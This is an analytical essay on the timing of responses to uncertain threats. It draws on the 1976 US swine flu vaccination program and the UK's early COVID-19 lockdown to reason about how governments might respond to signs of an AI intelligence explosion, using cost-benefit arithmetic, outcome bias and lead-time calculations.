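# Acting too early or too late: the 1976 swine flu program, early COVID-19 and AI takeoff

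## What makes a response too early or too late?

Governments often have to respond to a danger before they know how serious it is. Acting on weak evidence can waste money, damage public trust or even injure people over a threat that never arrives. Waiting for strong evidence can let the threat grow too large for the response to work. The American swine flu program of 1976 is a standard example of acting too early, and the early response to COVID-19 is a standard example of acting too late. Both bear on the newer problem of how to respond to signs that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to speed itself up.

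In March 1976 President Gerald Ford announced a program to vaccinate the whole US population against a new strain of swine flu, because health officials feared a repeat of the deadly 1918 pandemic. Vaccinations began on October 1 and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. On December 16 the government suspended the program to examine evidence that the vaccine was causing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that causes weakness or paralysis.

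COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019 and was spreading quickly through Europe by March 2020. The UK government advised self-isolation and social distancing on March 16 and imposed a lockdown on March 23. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* described the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late" and concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier.

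### AI takeoff and the intelligence explosion

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, but the term doesn't specify how long that takes. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, describes a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, counted a takeoff as fast if it took minutes to days. A report on takeoff speeds from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy uses an earlier starting point. It measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to when it could readily automate 100%. By this measure, a takeoff could be well under way while people still did most kinds of work better than machines.

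An intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI systems speeding up the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a still better machine. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the effective research workforce, the larger workforce builds better systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. They use the word "explosion" only for a loop strong enough to compress years of advances into months or less.

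In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) allows that the loop might be weaker than that, only multiplying the speed of progress by a fixed amount, or that its gains might quickly fade. Good ideas may get harder to find, experiments need computing hardware that takes years to build, and a single training run can last three months or more.

Researchers disagree about how close an intelligence explosion is, partly because its early stages would look much like ordinary fast progress. Ord points out that exponential growth often describes the start of a process well, even when the process later levels off into an S-shaped curve. Chan and colleagues want governments to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, but concede that the term still needs a precise definition.

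Even evaluators with privileged access could not say for certain whether a developer's models had crossed an early warning threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the AI developer Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their previous pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says it is plausible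 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Estimates of AI progress also depend on what researchers measure. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, documents acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may be slower on messier work. Two commentators drew nearly opposite conclusions within two weeks of each other in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement less than a year away. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research than the popular forecasts imply.

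### False alarms and misses

A decision-maker who cannot yet tell whether a threat is real can act or wait, and the threat may or may not turn out to be real, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Threat is real | Threat is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Timely response: the measure costs something and prevents harm | False alarm: the measure costs something and prevents nothing |
| Wait | Miss: people suffer harm that earlier action would have prevented | Justified restraint: no harm and no cost |

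A false alarm is acting against a threat that does not arrive. A miss is failing to act in time against one that does, so a government can act forcefully and still miss. For example, the UK locked down in March 2020, and the Inquiry rejects the criticism that the lockdown was wrong but finds that it came too late.

The table does not settle which row to choose, and in 1976 a version of it misled people. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the swine flu program for the US health secretary and gave their conclusions in *Reflections*, the last chapter of their 1978 study. The epidemiologist Reuel Stallones told them that a four-cell table like this best showed the reasoning of the expert committee that met in March 1976. A program with a pandemic, a program without one, and no program without a pandemic all counted as equally good for public health. Only a pandemic without a program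 counted as a loss, so vaccination could never be the wrong choice, however unlikely the pandemic.

Neustadt and Fineberg call this simplistic, and the trouble lies in the false alarm cell, which the committee's logic treats as free. Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the threat is real, that it prevents harm B if the threat is real, and that the chance of a real threat is p. Acting is then worthwhile on average when

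p × B > C.

If C is zero, any chance justifies action. Once C includes side effects, money and the credibility of the health service, someone has to estimate both p and B.

### Sound decisions with bad outcomes

The same inequality shows why an outcome is a poor guide to whether a decision was good. Suppose a threat has a one in ten chance of being real, and a measure that costs 1 unit would prevent 50 units of harm if it is. Acting prevents 5 units of harm on average, which is more than it costs, so a sensible government acts, even though it will raise a false alarm nine times in ten. A government that always waited would look prudent nine times in ten and lose 50 units the rest of the time.

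Hindsight judgment means judging a decision by how events turned out, while foresight judgment means judging it by what people knew when they made it. Most of us mix up the two without noticing. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the reasoning. Across five studies, they still rated the thinking as better and the decision-maker as more competent when the outcome was good. One of the original experiments had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 that found the effect again.

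The absence of a pandemic in 1976 does not by itself show that the swine flu program was a mistake. Neustadt and Fineberg write that no pandemic was always the more likely outcome, and that almost every expert told the head of the program so. A false alarm was therefore the most likely result of going ahead, whether or not the program was wise. Likewise, the deaths of 2020 do not by themselves prove negligence. The Inquiry has a stronger argument than the death toll. By March 13 it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates, and a lockdown one week earlier would have begun after that, on March 16.

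Foresight judgment can excuse people who never looked for the facts. The Inquiry found that limited testing and poor surveillance kept decision-makers from appreciating how far the virus had spread undetected. Some of their ignorance was avoidable, so a fair foresight judgment has to count both what officials knew and what they could have found out with reasonable effort.

### Doubling time and lead time

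So far the threat has stood still while the government made up its mind. Epidemics do not. The doubling time of a growing quantity is how long it takes to double, and the delay factor is how many times larger the quantity becomes during a delay. For a delay of d and a doubling time of T,

delay factor = 2^(d/T).

If a quantity doubles every 3 days, a 7-day delay lets it grow by a factor of 2^(7/3), or about 5. This calculation assumes steady growth, which never lasts forever, and it measures the quantity's size, which may differ from the damage done.

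Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and the measure taking effect. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated from European data that cases doubled about every three days before social distancing began, and that a measure's impact typically became visible only nine days after it started. Nine days is three doublings, so daily cases would rise about eightfold before anyone could see whether the measure was working. Most of the lag came from the days infected people took to develop symptoms and then to become ill enough for a hospital to test them. The same lag made the epidemic look smaller than it was before any measure began, because each day's case count reflected infections from more than a week earlier, when the epidemic was roughly an eighth as large.

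Pellis and colleagues concluded that these two durations mattered more for timing than a precise value of the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. They also noted that doubling a region's hospital capacity would take immense effort and gain only three days, or one doubling time.

When a measure's lead time is long relative to the doubling time of infections, the decision has to be made before the evidence is in. If hospitals will fail once 100,000 people are infected, and infections double every 3 days, a measure with a lead time of 9 days has to begin when there are 12,500 infections. With a lead time of 30 days, infections double ten times, a factor of about 1,000, so the decision has to be made at roughly 100 infections. Few health systems would notice 100 infections, let alone be sure what they meant. With a lead time of 90 days, the decision has to be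 made before the outbreak starts. If infections doubled every 30 days instead, the 30-day measure could wait until 50,000 people were infected.

Several AI researchers fear that preparing for rapid AI progress will take longer than the time available. Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, while an intelligence explosion would compress years of progress into months. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use the term "evidence dilemma" for the resulting problem that anyone who waits for certainty will be too late to prepare.

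The reasoning is valid, but it would apply equally to any imagined danger that moves faster than governments do, and some of those dangers are not real. A short doubling time does not change p or C in the inequality, but it leaves no time to wait for a better estimate of p, which makes it more useful to find measures with a small C.

### Preparing, acting and undoing

Separating preparation from action is one way to keep C small. Preparation, such as buying test equipment, drafting an emergency law or making a vaccine, shortens the lead time of a later measure without imposing the measure on anyone. Closing schools and injecting people are actions. In 1976 officials combined making the vaccine and giving it to the population into a single decision with a two-week deadline. Neustadt and Fineberg accept that manufacturing may have been that urgent, since producers needed to buy eggs to grow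 the virus in. Mass injection was not that urgent, and they think the government should have decided on it separately.

Splitting a decision creates a risk that the second half never happens. An official might reasonably fear that a hostile budget office or an election campaign would block the injections when the time came. Neustadt and Fineberg propose a trigger, an observable event named in advance that starts the measure automatically. They suggest using a second outbreak of a given size.

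MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar case for AI. Little would be lost if much of the preparation they have in mind proved unnecessary. This is true of training experts or writing emergency plans, but less obviously true of preparations that need new government powers.

Measures also differ in how easily they can be undone. A health service can throw away a stored dose of vaccine, but it cannot take back an injection. A government can lift a lockdown, but this doesn't restore the lost months, and it takes some planning. The Inquiry found that none of the four UK governments had an exit strategy when they entered the first lockdown. If two measures offer similar protection, the one that is easier to reverse needs less evidence, because it can be stopped once someone notices it was a mistake.

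Waiting is less reversible than it seems when a threat is growing. A government can still act tomorrow, but the problem will be larger by the delay factor, and no later measure can undo infections that have already happened. With AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to bring many hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, which would leave little room for learning from mistakes. A temporary limit on AI research seems easier to undo, though it would delay benefits such as new medical treatments. Chan and colleagues support developing such limits but warn that a government could abuse them by slowing every company except a favorite. That power may be harder to withdraw than the limit itself.

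## What happened in the 1976 swine flu program?

### The outbreak at Fort Dix

The program grew out of an outbreak of flu at Fort Dix, an Army training base in New Jersey. Several thousand recruits arrived there after New Year's Day 1976, and by mid-January many had respiratory infections. A/Victoria, the ordinary strain that winter, caused most of the flu cases, but the state laboratory could not identify the virus in a few samples and sent them to the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency in Atlanta. One sample came from Private David Lewis, who had left his sickbed on February 4 for a five-mile night march, collapsed and died. On February 12 the CDC's laboratory found that Lewis and three other recruits had swine flu.

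*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) gives four reasons for the CDC's concern. First, the recruits could have caught the virus from one another, whereas people normally caught swine flu from pigs. Second, people under 50 were unlikely to have antibodies, because the virus had not circulated among humans since the 1920s. Third, both of its surface proteins differed from those of circulating strains, so recent bouts of flu would give no protection. Leading experts called such a change an antigenic shift and assumed that a pandemic always followed one. Fourth, they believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 20 million people worldwide, including about 500,000 in the United States. No laboratory test could show whether the new virus was as deadly.

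Public health officials were also expecting a pandemic soon. There had been antigenic shifts in 1957 and 1968, and many experts believed, on thin evidence, that they occurred roughly once a decade. In the week of the CDC's discovery, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics arrived every eleven years and that the country should prepare for the next one immediately.

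Investigators spent the following weeks looking for more cases. At Fort Dix they isolated the virus from a fifth soldier and used blood tests to confirm eight earlier cases, bringing the total to thirteen sick men and one death. Antibody surveys showed that the virus had spread much further. Neustadt and Fineberg report that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, while *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) puts the number at more than 200. David Sencer was the CDC's director in 1976, and Donald Millar ran the vaccination program there. By either estimate, most of the infected recruits had fought off the virus without becoming noticeably ill.

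Investigators found almost no swine flu outside Fort Dix. Nearby civilians had only A/Victoria, and the Army found no swine flu at its other camps. A few cases were found in other states, nearly all in people who had been near pigs. The World Health Organization knew of no cases abroad. By early March the flu season was ending. The virus might have died out, or it might have been spreading unnoticed and would return in the autumn.

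### From "possible" to "will"

On March 10 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts that advised the CDC, met in Atlanta to consider a vaccine. Everyone agreed that a pandemic was possible, and Kilbourne thought it very likely. Most of the others seem to have privately put the chance between 2% and 20%. They told Neustadt and Fineberg these numbers later but did not argue over them at the meeting, because they considered them personal judgments and not scientific facts.

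The committee had little time to wait for more evidence. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs, and they had just finished making vaccine for the following winter. Sencer and Millar explain that the industry would normally have slaughtered the roosters that fertilized the eggs at this point, and could not then have resumed production for several months. To have vaccine ready by the autumn, the government had to commit within about two weeks.

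The early discovery also meant that manufacturers might be able to supply vaccine to the whole country. In 1957 and 1968 the new strain had appeared too late for them to make vaccine on a large scale before the pandemic. Reuel Stallones, the epidemiologist who later described the committee's reasoning as a four-cell table, told the meeting that anyone who believed in preventive medicine had no choice. Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked what evidence would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but nobody answered him. The committee agreed that manufacturers should produce the vaccine and that officials should plan how to administer it.

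Three days later, Sencer finished a nine-page memorandum that set out four options. He addressed it to David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), but intended it to reach the president.

| Option | What the federal government would do | Estimated federal cost |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Leave the response to manufacturers, states and individuals | None given |
| Minimum response | Buy vaccine for 58 million people covered by federal programs and encourage everyone else to get a shot | Up to $40 million |
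| Government program | Buy vaccine for everyone and have state health departments give all the injections | $190 million |
| Combined approach (recommended) | Buy vaccine for everyone and use both health departments and private doctors | $134 million |

Three decades later, Sencer and Millar listed the recommended option second and described one of the others as a federal program without the states. The table follows the original memorandum, which Neustadt and Fineberg reprint.

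Sencer wrote that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter and that the decision was "go or no go". The program would aim to immunize 213 million people in three months, which the country had never attempted. He argued that the administration could tolerate wasted health spending better than avoidable illness and death. The two drawbacks he gave for his preferred option were its cost and the risk of immunizing some people twice. His plan included monitoring for complications, but he did not count side effects as an argument against it.

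On March 15 Sencer went to see Mathews, who had already asked James Dickson, a senior HEW health official, how probable a pandemic was. Dickson had said the probability was unknown. Mathews later told Neustadt and Fineberg that he took this to mean it was greater than zero, which was enough to require action. He said no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%.

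The same day, Mathews wrote to James Lynn, the president's budget director, that there was evidence there "will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall". He added that the 1918 virus was returning and that projections showed it killing one million Americans in 1976. He had apparently doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled since then. Neustadt and Fineberg could not tell whether Sencer had convinced him, he had not thought the matter through, or he was trying to impress the budget director.

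Mathews had treated two uncertainties as one, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. An expert who gave each a 2% chance, and thought them independent, would put the chance of another 1918 at 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. Even at 20% each, the chance would be only 1 in 25. Several experts at the March 10 meeting expected a fairly mild disease, because swine flu had been mild when people last caught it in the 1920s and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu.

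Who first put so much weight on 1918 is disputed. Sencer and Millar blame a member of Mathews's staff and say the CDC deliberately played down the comparison. But the second fact in Sencer's memorandum was that the new virus was related to the one implicated in the 1918 pandemic, which he said had killed 450,000 Americans. He did not predict that the new virus would be as severe, but a reader could easily have concluded that it would be.

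President Ford discussed the proposal with his advisers on March 22. Budget officials had given him a list of uncertainties, including that HEW's epidemiologists called the probability of a swine flu outbreak "unknown". Ford wanted to hear from scientists outside the government before deciding. On March 24 he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the two polio vaccines, and asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed. Everyone raised a hand, and nobody spoke when he asked for objections. He then offered to see anyone with doubts in private, and announced the program shortly afterwards with Salk and Sabin beside him. His public statement was more careful than Mathews's note. He spoke of a "very real possibility" of an epidemic and said that nobody knew exactly how serious the threat could be.

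### Children's doses and insurance

Congress approved $135 million, and Ford signed the appropriation on April 15. Theodore Cooper, HEW's top health official, told Congress that he wanted to vaccinate at least 95% of Americans, or about 200 million people. Specialists at the CDC had never expected to reach more than 150 million. The plan was to begin in July and finish before winter.

Manufacturers supplied test batches for field trials that began on April 21, with about 3,000 volunteers. The trials compared a vaccine containing whole killed virus with one containing virus that had been split apart. By late June the results showed that a single dose worked well in adults over 25. In children, the whole-virus vaccine produced immunity but often caused reactions, ranging from sore arms to high fever, while the split vaccine caused few reactions but did not produce immunity.

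Two doses of split vaccine might have solved the problem, but the trials had not tested a second dose. In March, several outside scientists had proposed testing one, but the planners did not act on the proposal because they had based the whole program, including the production schedule, on one dose per person. HEW had to order new trials, and doctors did not learn until the autumn that two doses four weeks apart were safe and effective for children. When the advisory committee recommended this schedule on November 15, only 8 million doses of split vaccine remained, enough for 4 million of the country's 57 million healthy children aged 3 to 18.

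The June results came at a two-day meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, where Sabin joined Alexander in favoring a stockpile, but most of the advisers voted to continue with mass vaccination. Within days, it became clear that the program might have no vaccine to give.

The obstacle to the program was liability insurance. In 1974 a federal appeals court had upheld a $200,000 award to the family of a baby who contracted polio after receiving a vaccine made by Wyeth. Wyeth had put a printed warning in the shipping cartons, but the court held that this did not adequately warn the people receiving the vaccine. Manufacturers concluded that in a mass campaign they could be liable for failing to warn millions of people. HEW's lawyers spent the spring of 1976 offering to take over the duty to warn by contract. On May 24, however, Merrell, one of the four manufacturers, refused to go ahead unless the government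 covered its legal costs for anything except its own negligence.

The manufacturers' insurers worried that even if the vaccine was perfectly safe, 200 million injections could lead to a huge number of groundless claims, and their usual contracts would require them to pay to defend them all. They had no experience from which to calculate a premium. On June 25 Leslie Cheek, who represented the insurers in Washington, told health officials that no company would cover the swine flu vaccine after June 30. The manufacturers kept making vaccine in bulk but would not bottle it, so nobody could receive a shot in July.

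In January, before the Fort Dix discovery, the CDC had proposed legislation to deal with injuries from vaccines. According to Sencer and Millar, a staff member in the Surgeon General's office returned the proposal with the handwritten note "This is not a problem." HEW had never approached the insurers directly, because it regarded them as the manufacturers' concern.

Members of the House health subcommittee suspected the insurers of exploiting the emergency and sent HEW back to negotiate. In July Mathews tried to broker a private insurance scheme, but it had collapsed by July 30. Nobody had found another human outbreak of swine flu anywhere for six months, and Congress looked unlikely to pass legislation before the summer recess.

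In early August, newspapers reported that people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia were dying of a severe respiratory illness. The families they had gone home to were not falling ill, so investigators soon doubted that it was flu. On August 3, however, Mathews told the subcommittee that swine flu was a possible cause. The subcommittee approved a liability bill by six votes to four. On August 5, the CDC announced that laboratory tests had ruled out swine flu, and the full committee stopped work on the bill. Ford complained publicly and telephoned the Speaker of the House. Both chambers passed the bill on August 10, although House members had no copies of it, and Ford signed it on August 12.

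Under the new law, anyone who believed the vaccine had injured them would file a claim against the federal government. The government could then try to recover what it paid from a manufacturer or another participant who had been at fault. This protected the manufacturers from the cost of groundless suits. The protection began on October 1, the start of the new fiscal year, and until then neither the manufacturers nor their insurers would let anyone use the vaccine.

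### Vaccination begins and stops

Vaccination began on October 1, about three months late, and more than a million people had received a shot within ten days. On October 11, three people over 70 with heart conditions died in Pittsburgh soon after getting their shots at the same clinic. The county suspended vaccination, nine states followed, and the news agencies began counting deaths across the country.

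Some deaths soon after vaccination were inevitable. Millar estimated that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 would die on any given day, with or without a vaccine. If clinics vaccinated hundreds of thousands of older people, dozens would therefore die within a day of their injections by coincidence. Autopsies showed that two of the Pittsburgh patients had died of heart attacks, and tests of the vaccine batch found no contamination. On October 14 Ford and his family received their shots on television, and the suspended programs began to resume. Neustadt and Fineberg think that health officials should have explained the expected deaths to the press in advance. Officials had discussed the issue but feared that raising it would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

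Vaccination continued to accelerate for another month. About 2.4 million people received a shot in the week of the Pittsburgh deaths and 6.4 million in the second week of November. The *Biweekly Status Report on the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1976) put the total at just over 30 million by November 27. Some small states vaccinated 80% of their adults, while San Antonio vaccinated nearly a third and New York City and Houston only about 10%. Neustadt and Fineberg could not fully explain the differences, but suspected that they depended partly on whether local health officials believed in the threat.

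No pandemic appeared. In November a man in Concordia, Missouri, tested positive for antibodies to the virus, but investigators could not trace his infection to pigs. They also found no evidence that he had caught it from another person or passed it on. A few infections in Wisconsin did come from pigs.

The CDC had set up a center to watch for flu outbreaks and vaccine side effects. Michael Hattwick, who ran it, expected some neurological complications and considered Guillain-Barré syndrome a likely one, but he did not know how common it would be. The consent form mentioned that severe reactions were possible but did not name the syndrome.

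The first warning came from a Minnesota doctor whose patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after a flu shot. The doctor had just heard about the possible connection on an educational cassette tape. Denton Peterson, an immunization officer at the state health department, reported the case to the CDC in late November, but the physician who took his call was not interested in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature and found earlier reports. By December 2 Minnesota had three more cases, one fatal, and Alabama had three. CDC staff surveyed neurologists in eleven states, and by December 14 they knew of 54 cases in ten states, 30 of them in people who had received the vaccine within the previous month.

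The experts Sencer consulted on December 13 advised him to continue, but by December 16 they recommended a one-month pause. Officials could not properly ask people to consent to a risk they had not yet measured, and measuring it would take weeks. Sencer telephoned Cooper, who consulted Salk and then went with Mathews to see President Ford. Ford agreed to stop. Because there was no swine flu to prevent, even a rare side effect was enough to end the program. Sencer and Millar argue that if swine flu had been spreading, the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed this small risk.

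The pause was officially temporary, but mass vaccination never resumed. In February 1977, after an outbreak of A/Victoria flu in a Miami nursing home, the new HEW Secretary, Joseph Califano, released a combined vaccine against A/Victoria and swine flu for people at high risk. He also removed Sencer as head of the CDC.

### Side effects

Before the program, an estimated 5,000 Americans developed Guillain-Barré syndrome each year, so investigators had to work out how many of the new cases would have happened anyway. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports a nationwide search for patients who fell ill between October 1, 1976, and January 31, 1977. It found 1,098, of whom 532 had recently received the swine flu vaccine and 543 had not. Another 15 received it only after falling ill, and the vaccination status of 8 was unknown.

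The two main groups of patients were almost the same size, but far fewer Americans had received the vaccine than had not. A rough calculation shows what difference this makes. Suppose that the program vaccinated 43 million people out of a population of 213 million. The rates of illness were then

- vaccinated: 532 ÷ 43 million, or about 1.24 per 100,000
- unvaccinated: 543 ÷ 170 million, or about 0.32 per 100,000.

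The difference is about 0.92 cases per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 extra cases in all. This calculation ignores age and the date of each injection. The published estimate, for adults only, is just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations. Most of the added risk fell within five weeks of the injection, and it disappeared after nine or ten weeks.

In January 1977 the CDC's advisory committee estimated the risk of death from vaccine-related Guillain-Barré syndrome at 1 in 2 million. At that rate, there would be about 20 deaths across the whole program.

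Some epidemiologists questioned whether the vaccine was responsible. Doctors had linked the syndrome to more than 50 possible triggers, including viral infections and lightning strikes, and closer surveillance could have found cases that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Writing in 2006, Sencer and Millar accepted that most experts saw a real excess of cases, but they still called the cause unclear. Publicity may well have made doctors quicker to report patients who had received the vaccine. But coincidence does not easily explain why the risk was higher in every adult age group and concentrated in the first few weeks after vaccination.

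Later analyses also found an increased risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. A research summary from the *New England Journal of Medicine* reports that people who received the 1976 vaccine were 4.0 to 7.8 times as likely as others to develop a severe form of the syndrome within six weeks. Studies of later flu vaccines found either no increase or about one extra case per million vaccinations, roughly a tenth of the excess in 1976.

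### Costs and claims

Congress appropriated $135 million for the program, of which the CDC set aside $100 million for vaccine, $26 million for grants to states and $9 million for administration and other expenses, according to *Answers to Questions Regarding Swine Flu Program* (1977) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress. Ahart testified for the GAO in *The Swine Flu Program* (1977) that about $103 million had actually been spent by September 1977, with some bills still to come. State and local governments had spent an estimated $24 million more. These figures leave out the cost of diverting staff from other work. In December 1976 a CDC immunization official blamed the program for a 64% rise in measles cases over the previous year, though he may not have been able to separate its effect from other causes.

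Manufacturers produced about 157 million doses, 43 million fewer than planned. Neustadt and Fineberg count more than 40 million civilians vaccinated, twice as many as in any previous flu season, while Sencer and Millar give a total of 45 million. Military and veterans' programs gave several million more shots, which may account for the difference. By either count, well over half of the doses went unused.

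The insurers, who had feared ruinous legal costs, stood to keep nearly all of the $8.65 million that manufacturers paid them in premiums. The claims went to the government instead, which had received 31, totaling $1.2 million, by the end of 1976. By September 1977 the amount claimed had passed $1.5 billion. GAO figures show that the government had paid little of this by December 15, 1978.

| Status of claims | Number | Amount |
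|---|---|---|
| Paid | 11 | About $36,600 paid |
| Pending | 2,959 | $3.04 billion claimed |
| Denied | 326 | $73 million claimed |
| Withdrawn | 44 | $51 million claimed |

The amounts claimed are a poor measure of the harm because claimants chose the figures themselves. The amount paid by 1978 is also a poor measure because almost nine in ten claims were still pending. Some disputes were about how long after an injection the vaccine could still cause Guillain-Barré syndrome. John Padgett fell ill 116 days after his shot, well beyond the nine or ten weeks of increased risk. The government accepted that he had the syndrome, and Judge Suttle wrote that the case depended on whether the vaccine had caused it.

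## Was the 1976 decision a mistake given what was known?

Sencer's memorandum gave a figure for the cost of acting. Judging the program by what was known at the time also requires estimates of the chance of a pandemic and the harm the vaccine would prevent if one came.

### The odds nobody compared

The historical rate of flu pandemics was a rough check on the committee's private odds of 2% to 20%. In *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, Fineberg says that major flu pandemics arise only about three times a century, which is about a 3% chance in any given year. The outbreak at Fort Dix was a reason for a higher estimate, and the experts could have argued about how much higher.

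Anyone who believed in Kilbourne's eleven-year cycle would have started well above 3%. But the cycle only worked if the 1947 epidemic counted as a pandemic, and that virus turned out not to have undergone a true antigenic shift. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's virology laboratory in 1976, points out in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that the gaps between the four recognized pandemics from 1890 to 1968 were 28, 39 and 11 years. Flu researchers meeting in Switzerland in January 1976, before anyone had identified the Fort Dix virus, were already questioning whether pandemics followed a predictable pattern.

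According to *Reflections*, the experts thought it unprofessional to put numbers on such judgments, especially in front of laymen, and Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give Mathews or Ford a figure. Neustadt and Fineberg reply that the numbers matter less than the discussion they prompt. If one adviser says 2% and another says 20%, each has to explain why. Without numbers, an adviser who expected a mild pandemic and one who thought a pandemic unlikely but potentially terrible could both support mass vaccination without noticing that they disagreed.

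The disagreement was large enough to change whether the decision looks like a mistake. Sencer and Millar put the program's cost at $137 million, slightly more than Congress appropriated. For the program to break even on average, the loss the vaccine prevented in a pandemic would have to equal that cost divided by the chance of a pandemic.

| Chance of a pandemic | Loss the vaccine must prevent to break even |
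|---|---|
| 2% | $6.9 billion |
| 10% | $1.4 billion |
| 20% | $0.7 billion |

### The expert survey of 1976

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published a careful estimate of the possible loss on September 30, the day before vaccination began. They combined an economic analysis with a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately and then revise them after seeing a summary of the group's answers. Dowdle reports that 15 scientists and epidemiologists took part in April and May. They put the chance of further swine flu outbreaks at 10%. If the virus did circulate, they expected an epidemic more like those of 1957 and 1968 than that of 1918. Some had been involved in the March decision, but they were still uncomfortable giving numbers and did so as a favor to a colleague who was writing a paper.

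Schoenbaum and colleagues calculated that an epidemic could cost the country more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. Assuming a $6 billion loss and a 2% chance of an epidemic, a $137 million program would cost slightly more than it could be expected to save, even with a vaccine that prevented all of the damage. To break even, the program would have to prevent 23% of the damage if the chance were 10%, and 11% if it were 20%.

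Their own analysis assumed a higher cost of 50 cents per person to buy the vaccine and another 50 cents to administer it, or about $213 million for the whole population. On these assumptions, offering the vaccine to everyone did not produce the largest net benefit, but restricting it to high-risk groups was not economically necessary. A program for adults aged 25 and over was worthwhile if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. Acceptance mattered because the analysis counted the cost for everyone in the target group, including people who did not turn up to be vaccinated.

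A simple extension of this result shows how much depended on the 10%. If the expected benefit is proportional both to the chance of an epidemic and to the share of adults vaccinated, the program breaks even when

chance × acceptance = 0.10 × 0.59 = 0.059.

If the chance of an epidemic was below about 6%, the adult program would lose money even if every adult was vaccinated. At 20%, it would break even with only 30% of adults vaccinated. This calculation assumes that benefits rise in proportion to the number of people vaccinated, which is a simplification because vaccinated people also protect others. Still, it puts the break-even point well inside the range of probabilities that the committee members had in mind.

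CDC specialists had expected to vaccinate at most 150 million people, or 70% of the population. At the survey's odds, an acceptance rate close to 70% would have made the adult program a reasonable bet in the spring. The study gave less support to Ford's announced program, which was for everyone. The study's preferred program left out young children, but Sencer and Millar remark that researchers now think young children spread flu very effectively.

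### Erring on the side of overreaction

Sencer and Millar's main defense is that when lives are at stake, it is better to do too much than too little. They call the financial risk of an unnecessary campaign minimal, at less than $500 million in 2006 dollars, and the potential cost of a pandemic "inestimable but astronomical". Ford told Neustadt and Fineberg much the same: "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

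This defense looks even stronger if we count deaths instead of dollars, even including the side effects doctors discovered later. At the estimated rate of one death from Guillain-Barré syndrome per 2 million vaccinations, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, the program would save lives on average if it prevented more than about 5,300 deaths in a pandemic. If the chance was 10%, it would have to prevent about 1,070. The historian George Dehner cites an estimate by Dowdle that flu caused over 400,000 excess deaths in the United States between 1957 and 1977, in two pandemics and twelve epidemics, an average of nearly 30,000 each.

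In March, however, nobody knew that the risk would be 1 in 2 million. The first field trials had about 3,000 volunteers. If none of 3,000 people suffers a particular injury, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A rate just under that would have meant about 200,000 injuries in a nationwide program. Sencer and Millar partly answer this concern by noting that doctors had used flu vaccines safely for years and that the military's vaccine had included a related strain without documented harm. A disaster on that scale was therefore very unlikely. But one of the lessons they list is that rare reactions come to light only after many people receive a vaccine, which was a reason to want some evidence of a threat first.

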